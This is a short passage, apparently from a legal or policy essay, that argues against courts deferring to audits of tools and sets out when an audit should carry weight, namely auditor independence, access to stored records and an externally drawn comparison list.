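Deferring to audits is riskier. The city department in New York also reviewed audits, and it missed nearly all the problems that the comptroller's staff found in them. Courts that deferred to that review would have protected the companies from challenge. Judges should give weight to an audit only if the auditor was independent of the agency and the supplier, had access to the stored records, and compared the tool's options with a list drawn up by someone else.
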